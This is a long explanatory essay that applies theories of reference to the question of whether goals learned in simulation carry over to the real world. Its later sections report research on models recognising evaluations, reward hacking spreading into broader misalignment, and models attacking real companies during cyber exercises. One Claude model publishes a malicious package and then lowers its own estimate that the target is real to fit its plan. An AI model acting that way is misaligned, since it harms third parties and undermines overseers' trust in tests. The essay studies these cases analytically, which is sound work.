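In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. He argued that someone on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have the same things going on in their heads and still mean different things by "water", because each has spent a lifetime with a different liquid.

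Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) begins with an ant that happens to trace a recognizable profile of Winston Churchill in the sand. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never had anything to do with him. The sceptic argues in the same way that the robot's goal does not extend to cardboard boxes. They resemble simulated parcels, but at the end of training the robot has never had anything to do with them.

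The book's best-known case is a brain that has always been in a vat, with computers supplying its experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes Putnam's version, in which the world contains only brains, a vat and the laboratory, all of which came about by chance. Such a brain has never had contact with a tree, so its "tree" thoughts are not about trees. By the same reasoning, its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is not about brains or vats, and Putnam concluded that people can know they are not brains of this kind. A parcel robot that has just finished training is in a similar position, except that people designed its simulator.

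In a 1988 paper on self-knowledge, Tyler Burge discussed someone who unknowingly moves between Earth and a twin of it, staying in each place for a long time. On the day of arrival, the traveller's "water" still means the liquid at home, so the traveller is wrong to call the local liquid water. After some years the word means the local liquid and the traveller is right, though nothing ever seemed to change. Philosophers call this *slow switching*.

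### Chalmers on simulated worlds

David Chalmers (2003) unintentionally supports the sceptic in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, where he argues that someone who has always lived in a simulation is mostly right about their world. In the film, Neo believes that he has hair, while his real body is bald. Chalmers argues that Neo's belief is true because his word "hair" refers to virtual hair, which is made of bits, and he has some.

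Chalmers argues that people who have lived in a simulation from the start have been talking about its chairs all along. If scientists discovered that a computation underlies atoms, they would conclude that chairs are ultimately made of bits, not that there are no chairs, just as nobody concluded from quantum mechanics that there are no chairs. Chalmers argues that living in a simulation from the start is one way for chairs to be made of bits. He does not rely on Putnam's theory of reference, which he finds too loose to prove anything. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and their use of the word had plenty of causes but referred to nothing.

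Chalmers accepts, though, that a virtual hand is not a hand when seen from outside the simulation. *The Virtual and the Real* (Chalmers, 2018) defends the view that virtual objects are real digital objects rather than fictions, and his book *Reality+* (2022) develops this view at length. The sceptic needs a view like this, because a fictional parcel could not have caused anything during training.

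Another of Chalmers's cases closely resembles the parcel robot's. Someone connects a person to a simulation without their knowledge, and a day later the person seems to be in a Las Vegas casino. The person's belief "I am in Las Vegas" is false, because their idea of Las Vegas comes from the world where they have spent most of their life. The parcel robot moves from a simulation to the real world, so by the same reasoning it is mistaken when it first thinks "parcel" in the warehouse.

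Chalmers does not think every word shifts like this. He holds that "friend", "philosopher" and "action" mean the same inside a simulation and outside it. "Delivery" plausibly does too, since a delivery is an action. But he thinks spatial words do shift. He credits his student Brad Thompson with the example of a planet where everything is twice as big, so that "one metre" there refers to what people here call two metres. So even if "deliver" carries over, "on the pad" might refer to a relation between stored numbers, and the robot's goal would then only partly fit the warehouse.

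### The rival view

On the rival view, a concept refers to whatever has the right structure or plays the right role. A simulated parcel slides when the robot pushes it, rises when the robot lifts it and can come to rest on a pad. A cardboard box does the same, so it counts as a parcel as soon as the robot starts working in the warehouse.

Chalmers's work also contains a middle position. Write $E(f,u)$ for the things that count as parcels in environment $u$ when environment $f$ has fixed what the concept refers to. The sceptic keeps $f$ at the simulator for good, which gives

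$$E(\text{simulator},\text{warehouse})=\varnothing$$

as long as no simulator is running in the warehouse. If $f$ moves with the robot, then $E(\text{warehouse},\text{warehouse})$ is the set of cardboard boxes. Chalmers thinks that a concept such as "water" or "hair" has content of both kinds. Its *secondary intension* keeps the reference where the thinker's actual environment fixed it, and its *primary intension* picks out whatever plays the role in the environment under consideration. The person on Earth and the double on Twin Earth share a primary intension, roughly "the watery stuff around here".

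If this is right, the designers can have the robot they wanted even if the sceptic is correct about reference. Whether they do depends on which kind of content the robot's goal follows, and a theory of reference does not settle that.

The rival view also has a weakness, because it lets in too much. In *Virtual Reality*, Juul (2019) discusses Chalmers's claim that a virtual calculator is a real calculator because it really calculates, and objects that virtual reality and games always implement only a selection of what they imitate. A simulated parcel has a shape, a weight and some friction, but no contents and no recipient. If having the same structure as a simulated parcel is enough, then an empty carton satisfies the goal as well as a full one, and so does a footstool of about the right size.

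### Which cause counts

The premise that a concept refers to its regular causes also leaves open which of those causes it refers to. When the robot reacted to a simulated parcel, a drawing program had produced the pixels from a stored position and shape. The shape came from a file that a designer wrote, perhaps after measuring real parcels. Each of these contributed to every reaction, so each is a regular cause. The sceptic needs the concept to refer to the stored position and shape, but someone could argue just as well that it refers to patterns of pixels.

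A child who has seen lions only in picture books still has an idea about lions, even though ink on a page caused every use of that idea. Part of the reason is that the artists had seen lions, or pictures by people who had. The designers of the warehouse simulator similarly built their parcels to stand for real ones. Putnam's vat has no such link to real things, because he specified that nobody designed it. His conclusion about the brain in the vat therefore does not automatically apply to a robot whose simulator copies a warehouse.

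Beisbart's *Virtual Realism* (2019) compares virtual reality with scientific computer simulations to question Chalmers's view of virtual objects. The comparison also helps in thinking about the robot. A meteorologist who studies a simulated storm takes its numbers to describe a real storm, not the computer's memory.

But unlike the meteorologist, the robot did not know that its simulated parcels stood for anything, and unlike children, whom adults teach what pictures are for, it was not taught this. Also, if a programmer changed a parcel's stored position during training, the robot reached for a different place at once, whereas moving a real parcel in the warehouse that day changed nothing in the simulator. The example of the child and the lion makes the sceptic's premise doubtful, but it doesn't establish that the robot's concept covers real parcels.

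Terry Horgan rejects a different step. He denies that the contents of a simulation meet the conditions for being what our spatial concepts refer to. Chalmers (2024) replies to him and two other critics in *The Simulation Hypothesis*. If Horgan is right and the same holds for a robot, then the robot's concept "parcel on the pad" could never have referred to data structures. During training, it either referred to nothing or already referred to an arrangement in real space, which the robot first encountered in the warehouse.

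### Moved without notice

Whether a goal about simulated things extends to real ones depends on how the robot is moved from simulation to the warehouse. In the simplest case, engineers copy the trained weights to the robot, and it starts work the next day. Domain randomization has made the warehouse look like another training scene, so the robot has no sign that anything has changed.

On the sceptic's account, the robot carries cardboard boxes to the pad all Monday because it mistakes them for simulated parcels. Burge's case suggests that its concept will eventually refer to cardboard boxes, but it doesn't show when. If a concept refers to whatever has caused most of its uses, and the robot made 10 million simulated deliveries and now makes 400 real ones a day, the change would take 25,000 days, or about 68 years. If recent causes count for more, it might take a month.

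Nothing in the robot's work would show when its concept changed. Its weights are fixed, it sees the same kinds of images, and it delivers the same boxes to the same pad before and after the change. Engineers deciding whether to trust it could ignore when the change happened.

### Moved and told

If the robot also had a language model, an engineer could explain to it that its old parcels were entries in a computer's memory and that the ones in front of it are made of cardboard. The robot might conclude that the boxes aren't parcels and stop work, which the sceptic's premises support. It might conclude that there are two kinds of parcel, which the rival view supports. Or it might conclude that the old ones were only for practice and were never parcels, which makes sense if it takes its concept of a parcel from the people who trained it.

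The robot has to work out what its goal applies to under a new description, a step Yudkowsky called utility rebinding. Facts about reference don't settle the answer. A thirsty traveller from Twin Earth who learns that the liquid in a glass is H2O may agree that it isn't what people at home call water, but will drink it anyway because it quenches thirst. A traveller who means the same thing by "water" but is collecting samples of the home planet's rivers would pour it away.

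Asking the robot what it means by "parcel" would not settle the matter either, because it could truthfully answer "I mean parcels" whether its concept referred to physical parcels or to simulation data. A common reply to Putnam is that his argument would leave people unable to know what their own words mean. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, rejects this reply, arguing that a causal theory is compatible with such knowledge. The robot might therefore know what it means and still have no words to explain it to an engineer.

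### Taught first from real photographs and text

The sceptic's opening premise does not hold for a robot that learned about parcels from real photographs and writing before it entered the simulator, because its concept came from real parcels. Like the person who seems to be in Las Vegas, the robot mistakes a simulated parcel for the real kind it already had in mind.

Training on text gives a network a further connection to real things. Burge argued in 1979 that people can have a concept they only partly understand because they rely on others who use the word. In his example, a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong, since arthritis affects joints, but his belief is still about arthritis. A network that learned the word "parcel" from millions of human sentences might refer to real parcels in the same way, although philosophers could dispute whether it relies on other speakers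 as a patient relies on doctors.

Pretraining does not guarantee that the goal uses the general concept of a parcel. The pretraining photographs and sentences include video games, so the network probably also has a concept of computer-drawn things. Reward in a simulator could strengthen behaviour that depends on the concept "computer-drawn parcel" instead of "parcel", because both apply to the same objects during training.

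### What triggers the evaluation

Two robots with identical weights, one trained in a simulator and the other in a physical warehouse, make the same movements if they receive the same images. On a causal theory of reference, they may still have goals about different things because their histories differ. So what a concept refers to, in this history-dependent sense, cannot by itself change how a robot with fixed weights moves. Its next movement depends on which inputs put the network into the state that earned reward before.

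What the robot's concepts refer to still matters for judging the robot, because it determines whether an action was a success or a mistake by the robot's own standard. An agent that thought about what its concepts referred to, and cared about the answer, might also behave differently after considering Putnam's arguments about reference.

Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* takes the approach that starts from triggers. The more strongly a situation activates the network's concept "diamond nearby", the more Turner's imagined robot favours approaching. Turner doesn't define diamond for the robot, but he expects it to steer towards typical diamonds without anyone having to decide which impure or oddly arranged crystals count. He points out that some people also come to want diamonds without a precise definition.

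Turner's plan relies on a good deal of learning in the real world. One reader who commented on the essay expected this learning to be slow, so that developers who trained mainly in simulators would get ahead. But with mainly simulated training, the commenter worried about "the difficulty of creating an agent that terminally values real world" diamonds, meaning one that values them for their own sake.

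Turner agreed that training in simulation would probably be faster for the same computing budget, but said he had not been trying to find the most competitive method. He wanted to show that a simple and widely dismissed idea, rewarding an agent for good events, might work at all. He did not address the point about simulated diamonds.

The essay partly answers this, since Turner wants the concept of a diamond to come from real data before the robot receives any reward. Some of the recordings his robot imitates also show people moving towards diamonds because they want them. His list of things the robot should not approach includes a sapphire, five chairs and a white shiny object that isn't a diamond. Another researcher suggested putting a label reading "diamond" under the stone to make the network's concept respond more strongly.

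A simulated diamond is not on that list, and some of Turner's other remarks suggest that he would reward the agent for approaching one. In a reply to John Wentworth, he describes further training in video games where the agent collects diamonds and text games where it looks for them, and he expects these games to strengthen the same concept. If they do, the concept responds to both simulated and real diamonds, and the agent may well value both.

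Wentworth argued that failing to reward a real diamond does little harm, but that rewarding a convincing imitation strengthens an interest in things that look like diamonds. Turner thought that such an interest would be more complicated for the network to represent and would get little reinforcement. In a simulator, however, every reward is for an imitation if the designers care only about real parcels. Turner's reply depends on imitations being a minority of the cases, so it does not apply to a robot trained mostly in simulation.

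### Soares's criticism

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a reply, *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, in October 2022. It does not discuss simulation, but several of its points apply there too. Soares expects training around diamonds to produce a mixture of interests, for example in glittering things, in stones cut in a certain style, or in being near a diamond rather than in diamonds existing. He sums up Turner's plan as a hope that at least some care for diamonds "makes it across the gap".

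Soares is more worried about what happens when a capable agent thinks over its mixture of interests and resolves the conflicts. Many human values respond only in some circumstances. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one after another, he writes, but people can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care about distant people as much as those nearby, or the reverse, and Soares thinks the outcome depends heavily on how they decide. An agent that has pursued parcels in a simulator and in a warehouse faces a similar decision when it learns that the two were different.

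Turner replied in a comment that he expects the other interests to exist alongside the one in diamonds, and that he never claimed to build an agent that maximizes diamonds. If the interest in diamonds is strong when the agent reflects, he asked, why wouldn't it reject any plan that leads to no actual diamonds? This argument is persuasive against plans that fill the world with glitter, but less so for simulated diamonds, because the answer then depends on whether the agent's own concept of an actual diamond includes simulated ones. Turner lists a related problem among the essay's open questions. An AI system might think that it is a robot with a body and later realize that it is running across a server farm, and he is unsure whether its interest in being near diamonds would still respond in the right way.

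### One real parcel or a million simulated ones

Most of these differences show up in a single choice. The old simulator is on a computer in the warehouse, and the robot has only enough charge either to carry one customer's parcel to the pad or to power the simulator overnight while a simulated robot makes a million deliveries. The robot understands both options, and nobody will reward it for either.

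The sceptic's account predicts that the agent will plug itself into the simulation, because only simulated deliveries count. The view that structure is enough predicts the same choice, because the one real delivery and the million simulated ones all count, and the simulation offers far more of them. To tell the two views apart, the experimenter has to offer a second choice, between delivering the real parcel and doing nothing.

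| What the goal covers | Real parcel or nothing | Real parcel or a million simulated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever caused the concept during training | No preference | Simulator |
| Whatever has caused the concept, after a long time in the warehouse | Real parcel | Real parcel |
| Anything with a parcel's structure | Real parcel | Simulator |
| Whatever plays the role of a parcel in the robot's present surroundings | Real parcel | Real parcel |
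| What people mean by "parcel", learned from photographs and text | Real parcel | Real parcel |
| Whatever outcome most strongly triggers the robot's concept when it plans | Real parcel | Depends on how it pictures the simulator |

The structure view predicts something different if the structure includes more than shape and movement. If a parcel has to contain something that somebody is waiting for, the simulated ones don't count as parcels, and the robot carries the real one. A robot trained on empty rigid boxes could not have learned this from them, but one that had read about parcels might already know it.

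People also disagree about the human version of this choice. Chalmers holds that life in a virtual world can in principle be as good as life outside it. Champagne (2024), a critic, repeats a story about a teenager who, on hearing the plot of a film in which the hero defends reality against a simulation, replied, "Who cares if it's real?" Champagne does care, but the two could agree completely about what the word "real" refers to.

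A robot of the kind Turner describes compares the outcomes it expects and favours the one to which its concept of a parcel responds more strongly, so its choice depends on how it pictures those outcomes. If it pictures the overnight run as the scenes it remembers from training, with parcel after parcel coming to rest on a pad, its concept will respond strongly and it will plug itself in. If it pictures a computer running in a back room, it will pick up the box. Soares noticed the same sensitivity in people who could drop a bomb but couldn't kill face to face.

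This test doesn't work on the original parcel robot, because its network learned from simulated warehouses that contained no computers running simulated warehouses. The robot would treat a plug and a screen as ordinary obstacles. Only an agent that knows what a simulator is, and that it trained in one, can prefer simulated deliveries to real ones or the reverse.

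## Agents that can ask whether they are in a simulation

The parcel robot knows nothing about simulators. Suppose the designers build its successor on a language model whose training text describes simulators and companies that train robots in them. When the new robot starts work in the warehouse, it can ask whether it is in a simulation, and what it does next depends on its answer as well as its goal.

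The agent may never ask whether it is in a simulation, and may keep delivering boxes as before. It may also notice the move to the real world and carry on, either because real boxes matter to it as much as simulated ones did or because noticing doesn't change how it acts.

A robot that mistakes a real warehouse for a simulation is harder to predict than one that knows the warehouse is real. It may cut through a group of staff to save four seconds because it reasons that simulated people can't be hurt. Or it may become more careful than usual because it suspects a test and expects engineers to be watching. The engineers then can't learn much from its spotless record about how it would behave unobserved. Its behavior depends on what it thinks the people running the simulation want.

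### Cannell's closed worlds

Designers could try to build an agent that cannot ask whether it is in a simulation. Jacob Cannell, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, proposed this in his 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. He wants developers to test whether an AI system has good values before they deploy it in the real world, much as car makers test designs in simulation. They would raise small societies of agents in simulation sandboxes, or *simboxes*, and watch how the agents treat one another as they grow more capable. The simplest simbox could be a text adventure in which a language model describes the world.

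The agents would spend their whole lives in worlds without advanced technology. They would have no words for "computation" or "simulation" and, Cannell argues, even less chance than an ordinary person of working out that they are in one. Magic would replace technology, giving the agents hard puzzles to solve and an equivalent of world-ending weapons. Human judges would watch from outside and read the agents' thoughts, but would never send their scores back to the agents, so the agents could not learn to please them.

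In the last test, the agent that has come to dominate its world must either sacrifice its life to resurrect all the others and give them lasting power, or keep power for itself at everyone else's expense. Cannell also suggests taking the other agents out of several such worlds and asking them which one they would like to return to.

Cannell thinks escape is unlikely and worries more about religion. An agent that expects a god to reward it after death has a selfish reason to be kind, so the judges learn little from its kindness, just as engineers learn little from the good conduct of a robot that thinks they are watching. The judges could inspect the agent's mind instead, but doing that for every important decision may be impractical. Human societies have repeatedly invented divine judgement, so Cannell wants world designers to write belief systems without it, or with gods who judge by rules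 unrelated to kindness.

One reviewer doubted that developers could build large enough simulated worlds. A village might be enough to expose a psychopath, but not to show how an agent treats outsiders, and an agent in a world with few resources might be less ambitious than it would be in the real world. Cannell answered that the agents would use most of the computing power, and that game designers already make worlds look far bigger than they are.

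A more serious limitation today is that the method needs agents that have not been trained on internet data. Cannell advises against putting a system trained on it in a simbox, partly because the system's awareness of simulations could spoil the test. The leading AI systems are language models trained on this data, so developers who adopted his plan would have to give up their main source of training data.

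### When an agent discovers its own hardware

Another reader objected that an agent's values might shift when it leaves the simbox. Inside, the agent's mind is not part of the simulated physical world, so nothing it does there can affect the computation that runs it. Outside, it would discover that its mind runs on a physical machine that it could find and alter. That opportunity never came up in training, so training could not have discouraged the agent from taking it.

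Cannell replied that people believed for much of history that mind and matter were separate, and that an AI system capable enough to be dangerous should be able to cope with learning that it has been in a simulation. His plan also does not require the trained agents to leave the simulation. Developers would use simboxes to compare designs, each consisting of a network architecture and a way of learning, and then train a new agent of the best design in the real world.

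This answers the objection as stated, because an agent that grows up in the real world never has to make sense of leaving a simulation. But it weakens the tests as evidence. Cannell himself holds that minds differ mainly because of the worlds they grew up in, and the new agent would grow up among computers and companies instead of castles. The test results carry over only if the design produces kindness in both worlds. The maze experiments give some reason to doubt that it would, since networks trained identically except for the random seed ended up pursuing different targets. Developers could raise many agents of one design in very different worlds and check that nearly all of them turn out well. But those worlds could not include computers, the feature the objection is about, because the agents might then come up with the idea of simulation.

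### Doubt as a restraint

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that an agent's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation could be useful, because it may lead the agent to behave in ways its simulators would reward. This idea is called *anthropic capture*. His paper *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* gives a reason why such doubt could be hard to remove. A realistic simulation needs only enough detail that its inhabitants notice nothing irregular, so it does not have to reproduce every atom.

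The amount of doubt required depends on the stakes. Let $q$ be the probability the agent gives to being in a simulation. Suppose that some forbidden act would gain it $G$ in the real world and cost it $L$ in a simulation, where the simulators would punish it. The agent holds back if

$$qL>(1-q)G,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

An AI system might gain from betraying people in the real world but lose from doing so in a simulation. If the gain and the loss are equal, doubt deters it only when it thinks a simulation is more likely than not. If the gain is 999 times the loss, it has to be more than 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. Doubt therefore protects people least when the system has the most to gain from betraying them.

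A published counterargument is that a very capable agent would soon work out whether it was in a simulation. People can build only small simulated worlds, so the real world would be the first one large enough to contain a plausible history of the agent and its makers. It also holds far more computing power than the agent itself, which the agent could confirm with physical experiments. To keep the agent unsure, its makers would have to alter its thoughts directly so that it reached false conclusions whenever it checked, even though it knew they were doing this. Anyone who understood a mind that well could give it good goals in the first place.

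This argument is convincing for an agent that has the time and freedom to investigate the real world, but less so for a chatbot that handles one request and sees a few pages of text, because those pages are easy to fake. In both cases, Bostrom's idea also works only if the agent expects its simulators to disapprove. An agent that thinks they want the task done whatever the consequences has no reason to hold back.

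### Language models trained in simulated workplaces

Language-model agents, like the parcel robot, already move from simulation to the real world. They learn to use software tools in practice environments, such as sample codebases and conversations with simulated users, and then work for real customers, whose requests contain typing errors and whose servers fail. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem of sim-to-real transfer in *AgentRobustBench*.

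Researchers collected 199 tasks in which a model must call the right tool with the right settings. They then created 3,522 harder versions by disturbing the tasks in 22 ways, each based on a bug report about real software or on a published study. They tested 21 models, most with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and measured how many percentage points each kind of disturbance reduced accuracy by.

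The team also tried domain randomization. They retrained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 disturbed tasks and compared it with a copy trained on clean ones. They left tool errors out of the randomized training to see whether robustness would spread to them.

| Disturbance | Typical loss, all models | Small model, clean training | Small model, randomized training |
|---|---|---|---|
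| Typing errors and rewording | under 5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Extra tools with the same name or a similar function | 10 to 20 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Misleading names and descriptions of tools | about 40 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| First tool call returns an error | about 30 | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Both copies solved about 64% of the undisturbed tasks. The randomized copy handled errors better, although it had never trained on any, apparently because it was more persistent. Among failures that followed an error, the clean copy had given up without calling a tool in 47% of cases, compared with 34% for the randomized copy. As with robots, randomization improved the skill, but much of the gap remained.

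Larger models did not reliably do better. In one family, misleading labels lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 43 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 51. The only closed commercial model in the study was OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest current systems.

The misleading labels are the closest parallel to the green pad. The usual mistake was to pick a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even though its description listed a higher cost. In ordinary software, a tool's name is a good guide to what it does, so a model can learn to rely on names just as the parcel robot could learn to rely on colour.

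Besides failing to carry over skills, models can carry over behavior that nobody wanted. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own production training, where some models discovered *reward hacks*, a form of specification gaming. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models that learned to cheat also became misaligned more broadly. The three researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, have since studied the effect outside a company's production training and published their code.

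The result suggests that what a model learns in an artificial environment can affect how it behaves elsewhere. The cheating on coding exercises came with a wider change in behaviour, much as the reward-seeking that grew during o3's training showed up across many different tests. Good habits learned on well-designed tasks might carry over just as broadly, so the finding is mainly a reason to check what the training environments reward.

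### How well models recognize a test

A model can only behave differently in tests if it can tell them from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 language models. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

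Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each commercial company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

Such tests partly measure writing style. Every judge rated transcripts with Claude's replies as more like real use than transcripts with replies from GPT or Gemini models. Such differences accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice on its own. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

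Developers often count how many times a model remarks, in its answers or its written reasoning, that it may be in a test. This count can mislead because a model may recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two successive versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

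The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the model Beam remarked on being in a test about as often in most safety evaluations as in ordinary use. The exception was tests of attempts to get around its safeguards. The developers take frequent remarks as a sign that a test is unrealistic, but add that infrequent remarks don't show that the model is unaware of being tested.

Researchers can also look inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, and they scored above 0.7 on the same scale for all six models in the study. Other teams, whose work Li and colleagues review, altered the internal activity associated with recognizing a test and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed too, so recognition affects what at least some models do.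 As with the two robots, a model that recognizes a test may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

Models do not always believe a statement that they have been deployed. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given this statement in their instructions still judged that they were in an evaluation between 15% and 55% of the time. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the figure by a further 13 to 27%. The models were right to be suspicious, since this was an experiment, but a model that discounts such statements in an experiment may also discount them when they are true.

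### Real systems taken for an exercise

In 2026 several language models broke into real organizations during exercises meant to involve only fictional ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the company's first account, from July. Anthropic was testing whether its Claude models could break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly set up the exercises with it. In three incidents a model gained access to real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

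Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the exercise included the company because the two shared a name. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded it was inside a complete replica. It eventually realized its mistake and stopped. When researchers re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept going, so they think the good outcome may have been luck.

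The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model planned to publish a malicious software package in a public library that programmers worldwide use. It noted that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, decided it was probably in a simulation, and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

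In July, Anthropic said the incidents happened because the models believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the transcript separately. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's output clearly stated this at only about 1% of steps, because the model explained away evidence that it could otherwise recognize.

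The researchers then re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the network was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It continued with the attack in about 45% of runs both with and without the stronger signs.

An agent that cared about real harm and was merely mistaken should have behaved differently. Suppose that completing the exercise is worth $g$ to it, that the attack would do harm $h$ if the target is real, and that it gives probability $q$ to a simulation. It should go ahead only if

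$$g>(1-q)\,h$$

At one point Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. By this rule, the attack made sense only if the harm was less than 20 times the value of solving a practice exercise. When researchers asked why it was proceeding despite that 5%, it changed its estimate to fit the plan, lowering it to 1 or 2% or less. At 1%, the attack would make sense if the harm was less than 100 times the value of the exercise.

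The model's belief about whether its environment was real still mattered in the extreme case. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time after three more turns of its own activity. Anthropic attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task, and found no sign of a goal beyond the exercise.

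Google's Gemini made a similar mistake in May 2026, in tests that Irregular also ran. InternetUA's *ШІ переплутав симуляцію з реальністю* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model entered the systems of three real companies, in one case by guessing a password. Each time, it stopped once it had identified the company as real. Google regards this as proper behaviour. Jack Cable, who runs a security company, replied that the main problem is that an AI agent could break into another company by accident.

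After the incidents, Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as an actual simulation and ran its models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Whenever the newer models did so, they had first stated that their environment was simulated. Because they were right this time, Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for a real network.
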